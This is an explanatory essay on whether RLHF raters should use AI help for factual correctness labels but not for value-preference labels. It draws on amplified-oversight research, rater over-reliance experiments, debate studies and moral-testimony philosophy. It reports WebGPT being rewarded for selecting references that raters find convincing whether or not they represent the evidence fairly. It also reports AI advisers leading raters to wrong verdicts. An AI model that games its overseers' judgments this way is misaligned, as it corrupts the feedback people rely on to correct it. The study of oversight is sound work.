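# Should human raters have AI help with factual correctness but not with value preferences?

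## What is the proposed rule, and what does it apply to?

Human raters, also called annotators or labellers, can now ask an AI to help them judge a language model's answers. The proposed rule would let them use this help to judge whether an answer is factually correct, but would forbid it for judging what people value or prefer. The rule applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on these judgments. Developers use RLHF because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer, while most people can read two answers and say which is better.

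### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks what year the Eiffel Tower was finished and whether it is worth going up, and the model writes two answers. Answer A gives the right year, 1889, in two curt sentences. Answer B gives 1887, the year construction began, and adds friendly advice about queues and the view. A rater reads both and records a preference, most commonly on a scale from strongly preferring A to strongly preferring B, according to Lambert's introductory book on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A five-point scale allows a tie, but the eight-point scale used in some early projects does not. Developers commonly keep only which answer won and discard the strength of the preference.

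The choices go to a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, spelled out the arithmetic for an OpenAI model that answered questions with the help of a web browser. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

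If two responses have equal scores, a rater is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one, and if one scores a point higher, the predicted chance that the rater prefers it is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. A tie counts as half a win for each response.

Developers then train the original model against the reward model. The reward model scores the original model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Nakano and colleagues got better results from a simpler method, in which the model wrote up to 64 answers to a question and the one with the highest score was kept. Raters take no part in this stage under either method, and the reward model's scores replace their judgments on questions they never saw.

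It matters for the rule that the reward model receives the rater's choice without the reasons behind it. If the rater picks answer B for its warmth and never notices that its date is wrong, the reward model receives the same signal as if the rater had picked B because of that date. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong.

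### What a preference record contains

Many projects collect more than a choice between answers. Raters for WebGPT spent about ten minutes on each comparison. The full procedure had them rate the trustworthiness of each answer's references, mark every claim for support and relevance, compare the answers on several points such as coherence, and then give a final verdict on overall usefulness. Most of the intermediate steps were usually optional. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, about 200 raters scored answers separately, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

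Some of these fields can hold a correctness label, which is a judgment whose truth does not depend on what the rater likes. A preference label reports the values or likes of the rater or the people the rater represents. A mixed judgment depends on both correctness and preference.

| Field | What the rater records | What it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | Which answer is better, or how helpful one answer is | Mixed judgment |
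| Support for a claim (Nakano and colleagues) | Whether a reliable reference or common knowledge backs it | Correctness label |
| Trustworthiness of a reference (Nakano and colleagues) | How far a reader should rely on it | Mostly a correctness label, with disputed cases |
| Correctness score (Wang and colleagues) | Whether the answer has all pertinent facts and no errors | Correctness label, though "pertinent" takes some judgment |
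| Coherence score (Wang and colleagues) | Whether the answer is consistent and clear | Mixed judgment |
| Complexity and verbosity scores (Wang and colleagues) | How much expertise and detail the answer contains | Correctness label, until the question becomes whether the amount is right |
| Humour and creativity scores (the Open Assistant dataset) | How funny or inventive the answer is | Mostly a preference label |
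| Written reason | Free-text notes on the choice | Either kind |

This list has few pure preference labels. The closest example comes from Open Assistant, an earlier dataset that Wang and colleagues compare with their own. Developers usually train the reward model on the overall rating, which mixes factual correctness with preference. Nakano and colleagues trained on that rating alone, and found no significant gain in accuracy when the model also predicted some of the other fields. In *HelpSteer*, the correctness score correlates at 0.85 with the helpfulness score, and the four narrower attributes together account for 73% of the variation in helpfulness. A rule written for two separate kinds of label therefore also needs a way to handle the mixed overall rating, the most important field in the record.

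### The kinds of help a rater might get

"AI help" can mean anything from a list of web pages to a finished label. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking assistant, built at Google DeepMind, that covers most of this range. The assistant broke a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and ended with a rating and a confidence score. The researchers could show raters some parts of this output and hide the rest.

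Evidence-only help gives the rater search results and word-for-word quotations, without a conclusion. Verdict help adds the assistant's rating as a recommended label. Jain and colleagues also tried a form of debate, in which raters saw two complete outputs supporting opposite ratings and had to choose between the two verdicts.

Critiques fall somewhere in the middle. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write comments on the flaws in a summary, and these helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. A critique need not include a label, but a rater who has just read about three flaws in answer A has probably been pushed towards B.

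A suggested label is the most straightforward kind of verdict help. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of subjective annotation tasks, annotators saw a quotation together with labels proposed by a language model. In some conditions, they also saw a notice that the suggestions came from AI. They still had to enter the labels themselves.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two more elaborate designs in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. One gave raters up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. The other divided a task into subtasks, had the model fill in those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. On a set of questions about cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so the raters were mostly reviewing finished work. This is close to full delegation,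 where a rater pastes the whole task into a chatbot and submits its output.

### The rule in one sentence

> A rater may consult an AI when giving a correctness label, and must give a preference label without consulting one.

For the Eiffel Tower question, the rater could ask an AI which year is right, but would decide alone whether a curt answer is better than a chatty one. The rule gives no instruction for the overall rating, where the rater has to weigh the wrong date against the friendly advice. This gap causes much of the difficulty with the rule.

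Before anyone could apply the rule, it would also have to specify which kinds of AI help it covers. Read literally, it permits every kind of help with factual correctness, including verdicts, though a project might reasonably want to allow only evidence. It also prohibits every kind of help with value preferences, so a rater couldn't read AI-selected quotations before giving a preference label, even if no recommendation came with them. For both kinds of judgment, the rule would need to specify whether ordinary web search counts as AI help, since some search engines now place an AI-written summary above the results.

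The rule is also about helping raters, not replacing them. Jain and colleagues call it "hybridization" when AI rates some items and people rate others. Their version used the AI's rating wherever its confidence was above 0.62, which left people with 280 of 1,918 items. The rule would not apply to the other 1,638, because they had no human label. Someone could accept the rule and still want AI to take over fact-checking entirely, or reject it and still want a person to give every label.

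Other parts of training also fall outside the rule. A program can check the answer to many mathematics problems, or whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g, and Lambert describes how developers build preference pairs from such checks without a rater. He also notes that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback instead of human data, and that the mix of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown. The rule therefore applies to less of training, though outsiders can't measure how much less. It probably still applies to some, because Jain and colleagues observe that developers who use AI raters still rely on human judgments to train and evaluate them. Whether the people making those judgments should have AI help is the same question as for people whose labels directly train a reward model.

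### Where the rule comes from

The half of the rule that allows AI help with factual correctness goes back at least to *WebGPT*. Its model had to collect passages from web pages while browsing and cite them in its answer, so that raters could judge accuracy without researching each topic themselves. Raters were instructed to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim, and did not have to establish independently whether it was true. Nakano and colleagues argued that this narrower question is easier to answer and that raters are more likely to agree on it. They also recognized that, because the model chose its own references, training rewarded it for choosing ones that raters would find convincing, whether or not they reflected the evidence fairly.

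For a separate comparison with answers from Reddit, the same project removed the references and gave new raters a short instruction sheet with three questions, on accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. Only the accuracy question came with an instruction to use a search engine to check any claim that was not obvious. This is an early case of attaching outside help to the factual question alone, although the help was a search engine rather than AI, and raters were not forbidden to use it for the other two questions.

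*WebGPT* belongs to a wider research programme formerly called scalable oversight and now often called amplified oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) defines its aim as human feedback on an AI's output that is as good as the person could give if they understood all the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect. The paper gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long. No lawyer could check all of it at reasonable cost, but a second AI could point to a suspect clause of a few lines, which the lawyer could judge quickly.

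Experiments in this programme mostly measure AI help by accuracy, which requires an answer key. Shi and colleagues, for instance, used only datasets whose reference labels were at least 90% accurate. A pure preference label can be checked only against the people whose preference it reports, so the case for keeping AI out of preferences has to rest on something other than accuracy scores.

One source of the rule is the idea that people are the authority on what they want. Shah and colleagues keep humans involved in amplified oversight partly so that "their values are upheld", and Jain and colleagues describe human preferences as a slice of data on which humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. Neither remark is an instruction to raters. The other source is a practical worry about data quality. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports banning language models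 from a task in which annotators chose between research plans, after one annotator was caught using a model in a pilot.

No published source appears to state both halves of the rule together. The closest is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how annotators labelled data for a family of reward models. They could use search engines and leading language models under strict guidelines that varied with the task and with how objective and controversial the comparison was. For pairs marked "objective", a language model judged each answer correct or incorrect before the annotator read it. The description of the protocol does not mention barring language models from the subjective pairs. If the guidelines did bar them, Skywork already followed something close to the full rule. The rule is therefore best understood as a combination of two lines of work, one on helping raters check facts and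 the other on keeping preference data human.

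## Why would AI help be acceptable for facts but not for preferences?

Developers collect correctness labels to learn something about the world, and preference labels to learn something about people. The argument for the rule starts from this difference. A reconstruction of the full argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a correctness label is right depends on the world, whoever gives the label.
2. So anything that makes correctness labels right more often makes them better, including an AI.
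3. AI help does make raters' correctness labels right more often.
4. Whether a preference label is right depends on what the rater, or the group the rater represents, actually prefers.
5. AI help moves preference labels towards whatever the AI suggests.
6. A preference label that has moved away from the rater's own view is a worse label, however sensible the suggestion was.
7. Therefore, raters should have AI help with correctness labels and should not have it with preference labels.

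Experiments can test premises 3 and 5, which are about what AI help does to each kind of label. The other premises are about what makes a label good, and experiments alone cannot settle them. Someone could accept every experimental result and still reject the rule, either by denying that a preference label should report the rater's unaided view or by pointing out that people often have no settled view until someone asks.

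Jain and colleagues state premise 4 very briefly when they say that humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI on human preferences. Nobody has to measure accuracy to establish this, because a person's preference is itself the correct answer. Jain and colleagues also give a reason for consulting people that doesn't depend on a definition. Human values keep changing, and although AI might become good at predicting what people would want, it is unlikely to predict this well in completely new situations without consulting them.

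The definition makes each rater an authority only on that rater's own preference. Developers often want to know what millions of users prefer, and one rater is not an authority on that. The recorded label can also differ from the rater's actual preference, since a tired rater can click the wrong box.

### What happens when raters adopt the AI's answer

A little arithmetic shows how the same behaviour can improve one kind of label and spoil the other. Suppose raters working alone are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and raters adopt the AI's answer with probability k, regardless of whether it is right. Then

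assisted accuracy = (1 − k)h + ka

In a hypothetical case, raters are right 75% of the time and adopt the AI's answer half the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises to 82.5%. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, their accuracy falls to 67.5%. The change in accuracy is k(a − h), where k is how often raters adopt the AI's answer, a is the AI's accuracy, and h is the raters' own accuracy. Blind adoption therefore helps when the AI is more accurate than the raters on the questions they are given, and hurts when it is less accurate. Both situations are realistic, since Jain and colleagues' AI was more accurate than raters over the whole dataset but less accurate on the sentences where its confidence was low.

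Raters can do better than this if they adopt correct suggestions more often than wrong ones. If the raters' own mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, help from the 60% AI in the example leaves accuracy unchanged when raters adopt correct suggestions twice as often as wrong ones, and improves it when they are more selective. Raters can be selective about facts because they can check a suggestion against something, such as a source or a calculation.

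Now suppose two answers are equally correct and differ only in tone. 55% of raters prefer answer A, but the AI always suggests B. If 30% of raters adopt the suggestion regardless of their own preference, the recorded share for A falls to 0.7 × 0.55, or 38.5%, which gives B a clear majority. Any adoption rate above one rater in eleven would be enough to reverse the result.

The reward model reproduces this error. Under the formula that converts scores into predicted choices, a model fitted to the true preferences would score A 0.20 points above B. A model fitted to the recorded labels scores B 0.47 points above A, so training favours the answer that most raters liked less.

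Recruiting more raters does not remove the error. With 100 raters, chance typically moves the recorded share by about five percentage points in either direction, and with 10,000 by about half a point. But the share still centers around 38.5%, so a bigger sample makes the developers more confident in a wrong number.

The same formula applies to preferences and facts. If p is the true share of raters who favour A, q is the share of the AI's suggestions that favour A, and k is the weight those suggestions carry, the recorded share is (1 − k)p + kq. For facts, developers want the share of correct ratings to be as high as possible, so an accurate AI helps by raising it, but for preferences they want to measure p, so any shift away from p is an error.

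This means an AI can distort preference data even when it is right about what most people want. If it correctly works out that the majority favours A and suggests A every time, the recorded share for A rises to 68.5%, and a divided public looks much more united than it is. The recorded share is accurate only if the AI suggests A exactly 55% of the time. Even then, some individual labels would be wrong, and developers with an AI that well informed could get the share from it without paying any raters.

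The arithmetic covers only suggestions that raters adopt or ignore, but AI help might also draw a rater's attention to something in an answer that the rater already cares about. That would change the label too, and it is much less obvious that the change would be an error.

### Whose preference should the label report?

The argument so far assumes that raters speak for themselves and that developers want to know what they think. Some projects use raters differently. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes three roles that raters can have, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. Coyne doesn't discuss AI help for raters, so the implications below are inferences from his account.

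In the extension role, raters stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every answer. Raters should judge as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to keep a label they disagree with. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When choosing raters, they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off.

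AI help with values may be harmless in this role, or even useful. The right label is whatever the designers would have said. That is a fact that doesn't depend on the rater's own views, and the designers can check raters' labels against it by labelling a sample themselves. The arithmetic for facts then applies, with h as the rate at which raters agree with the designers. An AI given the designers' guidelines and past decisions might well agree with the designers more often than a new rater does.

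In the evidence role, raters tell the designers something the designers didn't already know. Coyne separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community believes or prefers. For facts, AI help is acceptable on the same terms as before, but it causes a problem when developers collect several labels for each item and keep the majority verdict. Coyne connects this practice with Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority of fairly reliable voters is more reliable than any one of them if their mistakes are independent. Raters who consult the same AI share its mistakes, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

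In the earlier example, raters are right 75% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and raters adopt its answer half the time, so AI help raises each rater's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Most of that gain disappears when five raters vote; the majority is right 89.6% of the time without AI help and 91.3% with it. With seven raters, the unassisted majority is more accurate, by 92.9% to 91.9%. This comparison overstates the accuracy of unassisted majorities, because it assumes that unassisted raters make mistakes independently, while in practice they tend to get the same hard questions wrong. Still, a developer who checks only whether AI help makes individual raters more accurate could easily overestimate its value.

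Raters can give evidence about a community's views in two ways. They can estimate those views, for instance by saying whether most people would find a joke offensive. A survey could settle that question, and an AI might predict the survey's result better than a rater would. Raters can also say what they themselves think, as members of a representative sample. AI suggestions then cause the damage described above, just as a pollster would by reading out a recommended answer before each question.

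In the authority role, labels count because of who gives them. Coyne compares a random and representative group of raters to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give developers a reason to act even if the developers disagree with them. He doesn't think a lone rater has this authority, and he argues that developers probably also have to consent to it.

An AI's prediction can't replace a rater's own decision about values, even if the prediction is accurate. Someone who correctly forecast every vote in a parliament would still not have passed a law. If an AI chooses the labels, the labels lose the authority that made them binding, even if the rater would have chosen the same ones.

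Members of parliament consult advisers and their votes still count, so the authority role doesn't by itself rule out AI help with values. But it matters a great deal who supplies the adviser. Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent", because selecting or coaching raters to agree with the designers destroys the independence on which their authority depends. An assistant that the same company built around its own guidelines could have the same effect, and it would be harder to notice. The company could then tell the public that representative raters had made a choice, when the choice had come mostly from the company itself. Coyne warns about this sort of "responsibility laundering", where developers seem to hand over responsibility that they have kept.

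The case for keeping AI out of preference labels is therefore strong when raters are a sample of the public or decide on its behalf, and weak when they stand in for the designers. Projects often don't make clear which role raters have. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could read this as a request to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. He recommends choosing the role separately for each kind of question. Where a standard exists, in the world or in a community's beliefs, he would normally treat raters as evidence. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the question, he would choose extension or authority. A project that followed this advice would probably need different rules on AI help for different questions, including different questions about values.

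### The same asymmetry in moral philosophy

Philosophers have long argued over a similar difference between relying on other people for facts and relying on them for judgments about morality or taste. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps answers questions about streets. Depending on the moral app seems wrong to many people, including Howell, even though depending on the map seems reasonable. He thinks depending on the moral app would still seem wrong if there were objective moral truths and experts who knew them.

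Hills gives a more everyday example in *Moral Testimony* (2013). If you are wondering whether to eat meat, nobody objects to your asking a friend whether animals can suffer and believing the answer. But it seems odd to ask the friend whether eating meat is wrong and simply believe the answer. Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), presents this oddity as a problem for the view that there are moral facts. If there are moral facts, and some people know them better than others, deferring to a moral expert should be no stranger than deferring to a geographer.

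Howell doesn't think distrust is enough to explain why deferring to others seems worse on moral questions than on factual ones. Moral advisers may be harder to trust, because they may be mistaken or want to manipulate us. But adopting an adviser's moral belief would still seem wrong even if a brain scanner could reveal what they sincerely believed, which would rule out manipulation. Howell also describes a person with amnesia who learns what they used to believe. They could sensibly accept their old belief about their wife's name, but accepting their old belief about abortion on the same basis would be troubling, although they have no special reason to distrust their former self.

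According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, deferring on moral questions is suspicious because it means deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to answer than we are. If that is right, the suspicion should fade when an adviser is better placed. The asymmetry between facts and preferences would then be less permanent, because the ban on AI help with values would depend on how good the AI is. The argument from preference labels is meant to avoid that dependence.

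Hills has a different explanation, based on moral understanding. People with moral understanding know why something is right or wrong, can explain it in their own words, and can work out what follows in similar cases. People rarely gain these abilities by being told the answer. Hills adapts Kant's example of a shopkeeper who gives customers the right change. If the shopkeeper does it only because someone said it was right, the action is right but, in Hills's view, lacks moral worth, because the shopkeeper didn't act on the reasons that make it right.

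This explanation doesn't transfer well to raters. The purpose of a labelling project is to produce good labels, and whether the work makes raters more virtuous matters little to that purpose. Even for ordinary moral life, Hills concludes only that trusting moral testimony is typically less than ideal, and that some people should do it because their own judgment is poor. A blog post replying to her, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), adds that something can be less than ideal without being bad.

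Hills writes in her notes that if a moral judgment only expressed the speaker's own attitude, there would seem to be no reason to trust anyone else's. Few philosophers would find this a satisfying account of morality, and Hills points out that more sophisticated theories of the same family can't explain the lack of reason to trust others so easily. But the account describes a plain preference label well. Raters who say they prefer the chatty answer are reporting their own attitude, and an expert's opinion of that answer is no evidence about whether they have that attitude.

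Howell makes a similar distinction about taste. He sees nothing wrong with asking his wife which shirt looks best and wearing the one she picks, but it would be strange for him to assert that plaid looks great on plaid if he couldn't see it himself. A preference label is more like the assertion than the choice of shirt, so a rater who enters an AI's choice as a personal preference has made a false report.

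Howell also separates kinds of moral deference that the rule would treat alike. Take the rater from the Eiffel Tower example, who has to choose between a curt answer with the right date and a friendly answer with the wrong one:

- The rater could ask the AI which date is right and then choose. Howell calls this empirical deference, and finds it unproblematic.
- The rater could tell the AI that accuracy matters more to them than friendliness, and ask which answer fits that better. This is derivative deference, where the adviser works as a "moral calculator" on values the person already holds. Howell finds it somewhat troubling, and more so if the person doesn't know which values went into the result.
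- The rater could simply ask which answer is better and accept the values behind the reply. This is foundational deference, which Howell finds the most troubling.

A ban on consulting AI for any preference label covers all of these, but the argument based on what the label measures is strongest against the last.

### The case against the asymmetry

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that relying on others for moral beliefs is no more problematic than relying on them for anything else. Sliwa thinks the usual examples seem disturbing for other reasons. In one, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should save the child and ruin his expensive suit. Sliwa thinks we are shocked that Sam doesn't know the answer, but given that he doesn't, phoning a friend is the best thing he can do. In other examples, people ask for moral advice so that they will have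 someone to blame. It would be just as bad for a researcher to leave all the data analysis to a colleague for the same reason.

Sliwa also describes ordinary cases in which taking moral advice seems wise, such as when people know that self-interest is distorting their judgment or that someone else notices things they miss. In one case, which is very close to a rater's work, Anna wants to be polite but can't always tell whether an email she is writing is rude. When she is uncertain, she relies on a friend who is better at judging this. Perhaps an AI could also notice rudeness that Anna misses. If so, a rule that kept AI out of such judgments would make the labels worse.

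The best reply is that Anna's question has a standard outside herself. Sliwa says that an email is rude if the recipient would be reasonably offended by it, so Anna can be wrong about whether it is rude, and someone else can correct her. Nobody could correct her in the same way about which of two emails she would rather receive. Anna's case is therefore a good objection to a rule that divides facts from values, but not to a rule that divides questions with an outside standard from questions about the rater's own preference. However, the second rule would allow AI help with many judgments of rudeness, fairness and harm, which look like value judgments.

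Hills and Sliwa also disagree about whether the form of the help matters. In an earlier article that Sliwa quotes, Hills accepted moral advice that people assess critically and use to guide their own thinking, and objected only to people simply believing what they are told. On that view, a rater could read an AI's critique of two answers but should not see its verdict. Sliwa replies that more reflection can be the wrong remedy for people who know they are biased, because they may talk themselves out of good advice. This might be true in another of her examples, where someone is deciding whether to ask richer in-laws to pay more for a wedding. It seems less likely to be true of a rater who has nothing at stake and whose unassisted reaction is what the developer wants to record.

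Part of Sliwa's argument supports caution about AI help. She agrees that it is a mistake to settle whether eating meat is wrong by asking one friend, because the question is controversial and an equally sensible friend would have given the opposite answer. Raters who all consult the same AI are in this position on every disputed question of value, since they all rely on one adviser. Sliwa applies the principle to facts too, using the example of a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake. If she is right, a project that allows AI help with correctness labels should still be wary of AI verdicts on facts that experts dispute.

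## Does AI help make correctness labels more accurate?

The argument for the rule assumes that AI help makes raters judge facts more accurately. Jain and colleagues ran probably the most detailed test of this assumption. They asked raters to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged every sentence, and their majority verdict was the answer key. The researchers recruited less-trained raters for the experiment through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts.

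The AI was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. On its own, it labeled sentences more accurately than people did without its help. It matched the answer key on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for single raters, who could search the web, and 80.6% for the majority vote of several raters. An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.

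### Dividing the sentences between people and AI

The researchers had the AI check every sentence 50 times to find the ones it was likely to get wrong. They discarded attempts with formatting errors and defined the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining attempts that reached the most common verdict. If 20 of 33 remaining attempts called a sentence accurate and the rest called it inaccurate, the confidence was 0.61.

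On the 280 sentences left to people, where this confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with about 30 more sentences labelled correctly than by the AI alone. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

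These raters had no AI help. The researchers next tested whether the AI could help people judge the same 280 sentences. This is a hard test because the AI was worse at judging these sentences than the people it was supposed to help.

### Ten ways of showing the AI's work

For this test, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, always with a warning that it could be misleading. In the table below, "no clear change" means the difference from the unassisted group was small enough to be due to chance.

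| What raters saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3%, higher | 79.3%, higher | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Quotations and reasoning | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
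| Quotations, reasoning and confidence | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8%, no clear change | 86%, higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84%, higher | Lower |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

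Raters became more accurate overall only when they saw search results with quotations selected by the AI, but not the AI's verdict. Nearly all of the gain came from sentences where that verdict was right. When it was wrong, the quotations did no measurable harm, perhaps because the AI had sometimes found a useful passage but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, so much of the benefit seems to come from the AI picking out the few relevant lines.

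Raters who saw the quotations, the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the AI was right. But their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% for raters without help. This is over-reliance, since they would have done better on those sentences without the AI's help. Adding a confidence score didn't prevent it, even though the scores on these sentences were low. Showing a verdict and a confidence score without reasons also caused it.

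Evidence-only help is not always best. If raters behaved the same way on other sentences, showing them quotations, reasoning and a verdict would produce more accurate labels than quotations alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. This calculation is rough because people may treat AI advice differently when a sentence is easier. However, Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays beat quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. The AI alone was even more accurate on those sentences, so showing raters its verdict would make sense there only if a project wanted a human label on every item.

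The researchers also offered some groups a bonus worth an hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unassisted raters scored 67.1% with a bonus and 61.4% without one, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. The bonus did not stop raters who saw verdicts from relying on them too much. Among raters with a bonus, those who saw quotations scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters took longer with every kind of display than without one.

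### What changed when raters had practice

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw quotations, so they could take a majority vote on each sentence. The majority vote was correct for 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using these votes for the 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set, two percentage points higher than with unassisted raters.

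But the researchers accept that practice, rather than the quotations, may explain some of the two-point improvement. The unassisted ratings came from the first wave of the study, while the new wave was open to people who had already taken part.

A third wave supports this suspicion. By then, single raters without AI help judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 difficult sentences they scored 74.1%, slightly better than raters with less practice had done with quotations. When the researchers again combined human votes with the AI's verdicts, overall accuracy was nearly the same whether raters had no help (90.3%) or saw quotations (90.5%). The fullest display now lowered single raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

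This study gives only weak support for offering experienced raters even the best kind of AI help. The AI was less accurate than they were on the sentences in question, so an AI more accurate than they are might still help them. But a project that tests AI help once on new recruits can't assume that the result will still hold a few months later.

### Which mistakes do people catch?

Over-reliance also depends on the kind of mistake the AI makes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw a table and a suggested figure, such as a company's emissions for 2020, and was asked whether the figure was correct "according to the AI". But the researchers had written the suggestions by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made with similar tables.

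Each participant saw ten tables. The researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with wrong suggestions. Average accuracy was between 66% and 68%, only about ten points above the 57% that someone would have scored by rejecting every suggestion without looking.

People caught 82% of suggestions with a mistake such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those that gave a figure for the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of suggestions that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Recognising that one suggestion was correct required people to understand two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% gave the right answer.

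All of these questions called for correctness labels, but people judged suggestions well only when they could compare the figure with the table, and poorly when they needed to understand a rule. This difference is likely to matter for language models' answers too. A rater who can easily check a date against a quotation may be unable to tell whether an AI has misapplied a tax rule.

Accuracy also varied with participants' attitudes to AI. About a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their views on AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more of the wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Sceptics were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who were favourable to AI. This is relevant to ordinary labelling projects, which rarely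 ask raters about their views on AI.

Beck and colleagues found that people who saw three wrong suggestions at the start were no better at spotting later mistakes than people who saw three right ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more mistakes but raised fewer false alarms, and the researchers' statistical model showed no overall change in accuracy.

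The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether suggestions made people more or less accurate. It does show which AI mistakes are likely to end up in the labels.

### Critics and debates

Researchers had been looking for ways to make AI help safer for several years before these experiments, including by giving raters critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments on mistakes in code. They tested it with contractors who worked on ChatGPT's training data. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on each review.

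Reviewers who started with CriticGPT's comments covered the serious problems in the code more fully than reviewers working alone, but no more fully than CriticGPT did by itself. They contributed mainly by deleting bad comments. Assisted reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own reviews, but more than unassisted ones. Help therefore reduced missed bugs but increased false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training a model, and did not have the resources to train models on both kinds of data to find out.

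In the same paper, researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people rechecked answers rated flawless without critiques, they rated only 6% similarly poorly. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had flagged a problem, while the 6% comes from a separate check without that selection, so the figures don't show that critiques quadruple the number of mistakes people find in a whole dataset. Some reviewers may also have agreed with a critique that was wrong.

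Another approach is debate, in which two opposing advisers are meant to expose each other's mistakes to a human judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared debate with a single adviser, using questions about stories the judges had not read. With human advisers, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time with a single adviser. With AI advisers, the figures were 78% and 80%, not a significant difference. The AI debaters quoted much less from the stories than human debaters did, and the single AI adviser was less convincing than a human one when arguing for a wrong answer.

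Good quotations were important in later work too. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges were wrong in 161 of 953 judgments. Most mistakes in debates happened because the debater with the right answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. When judges had a single adviser, they most often went wrong by failing to draw out the key evidence. Less often, in 14 cases, they followed a wrong adviser who had given no plausible evidence.

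A more recent experiment used claims about COVID-19, on which many judges already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single AI adviser. The debate result is encouraging for disputed facts.

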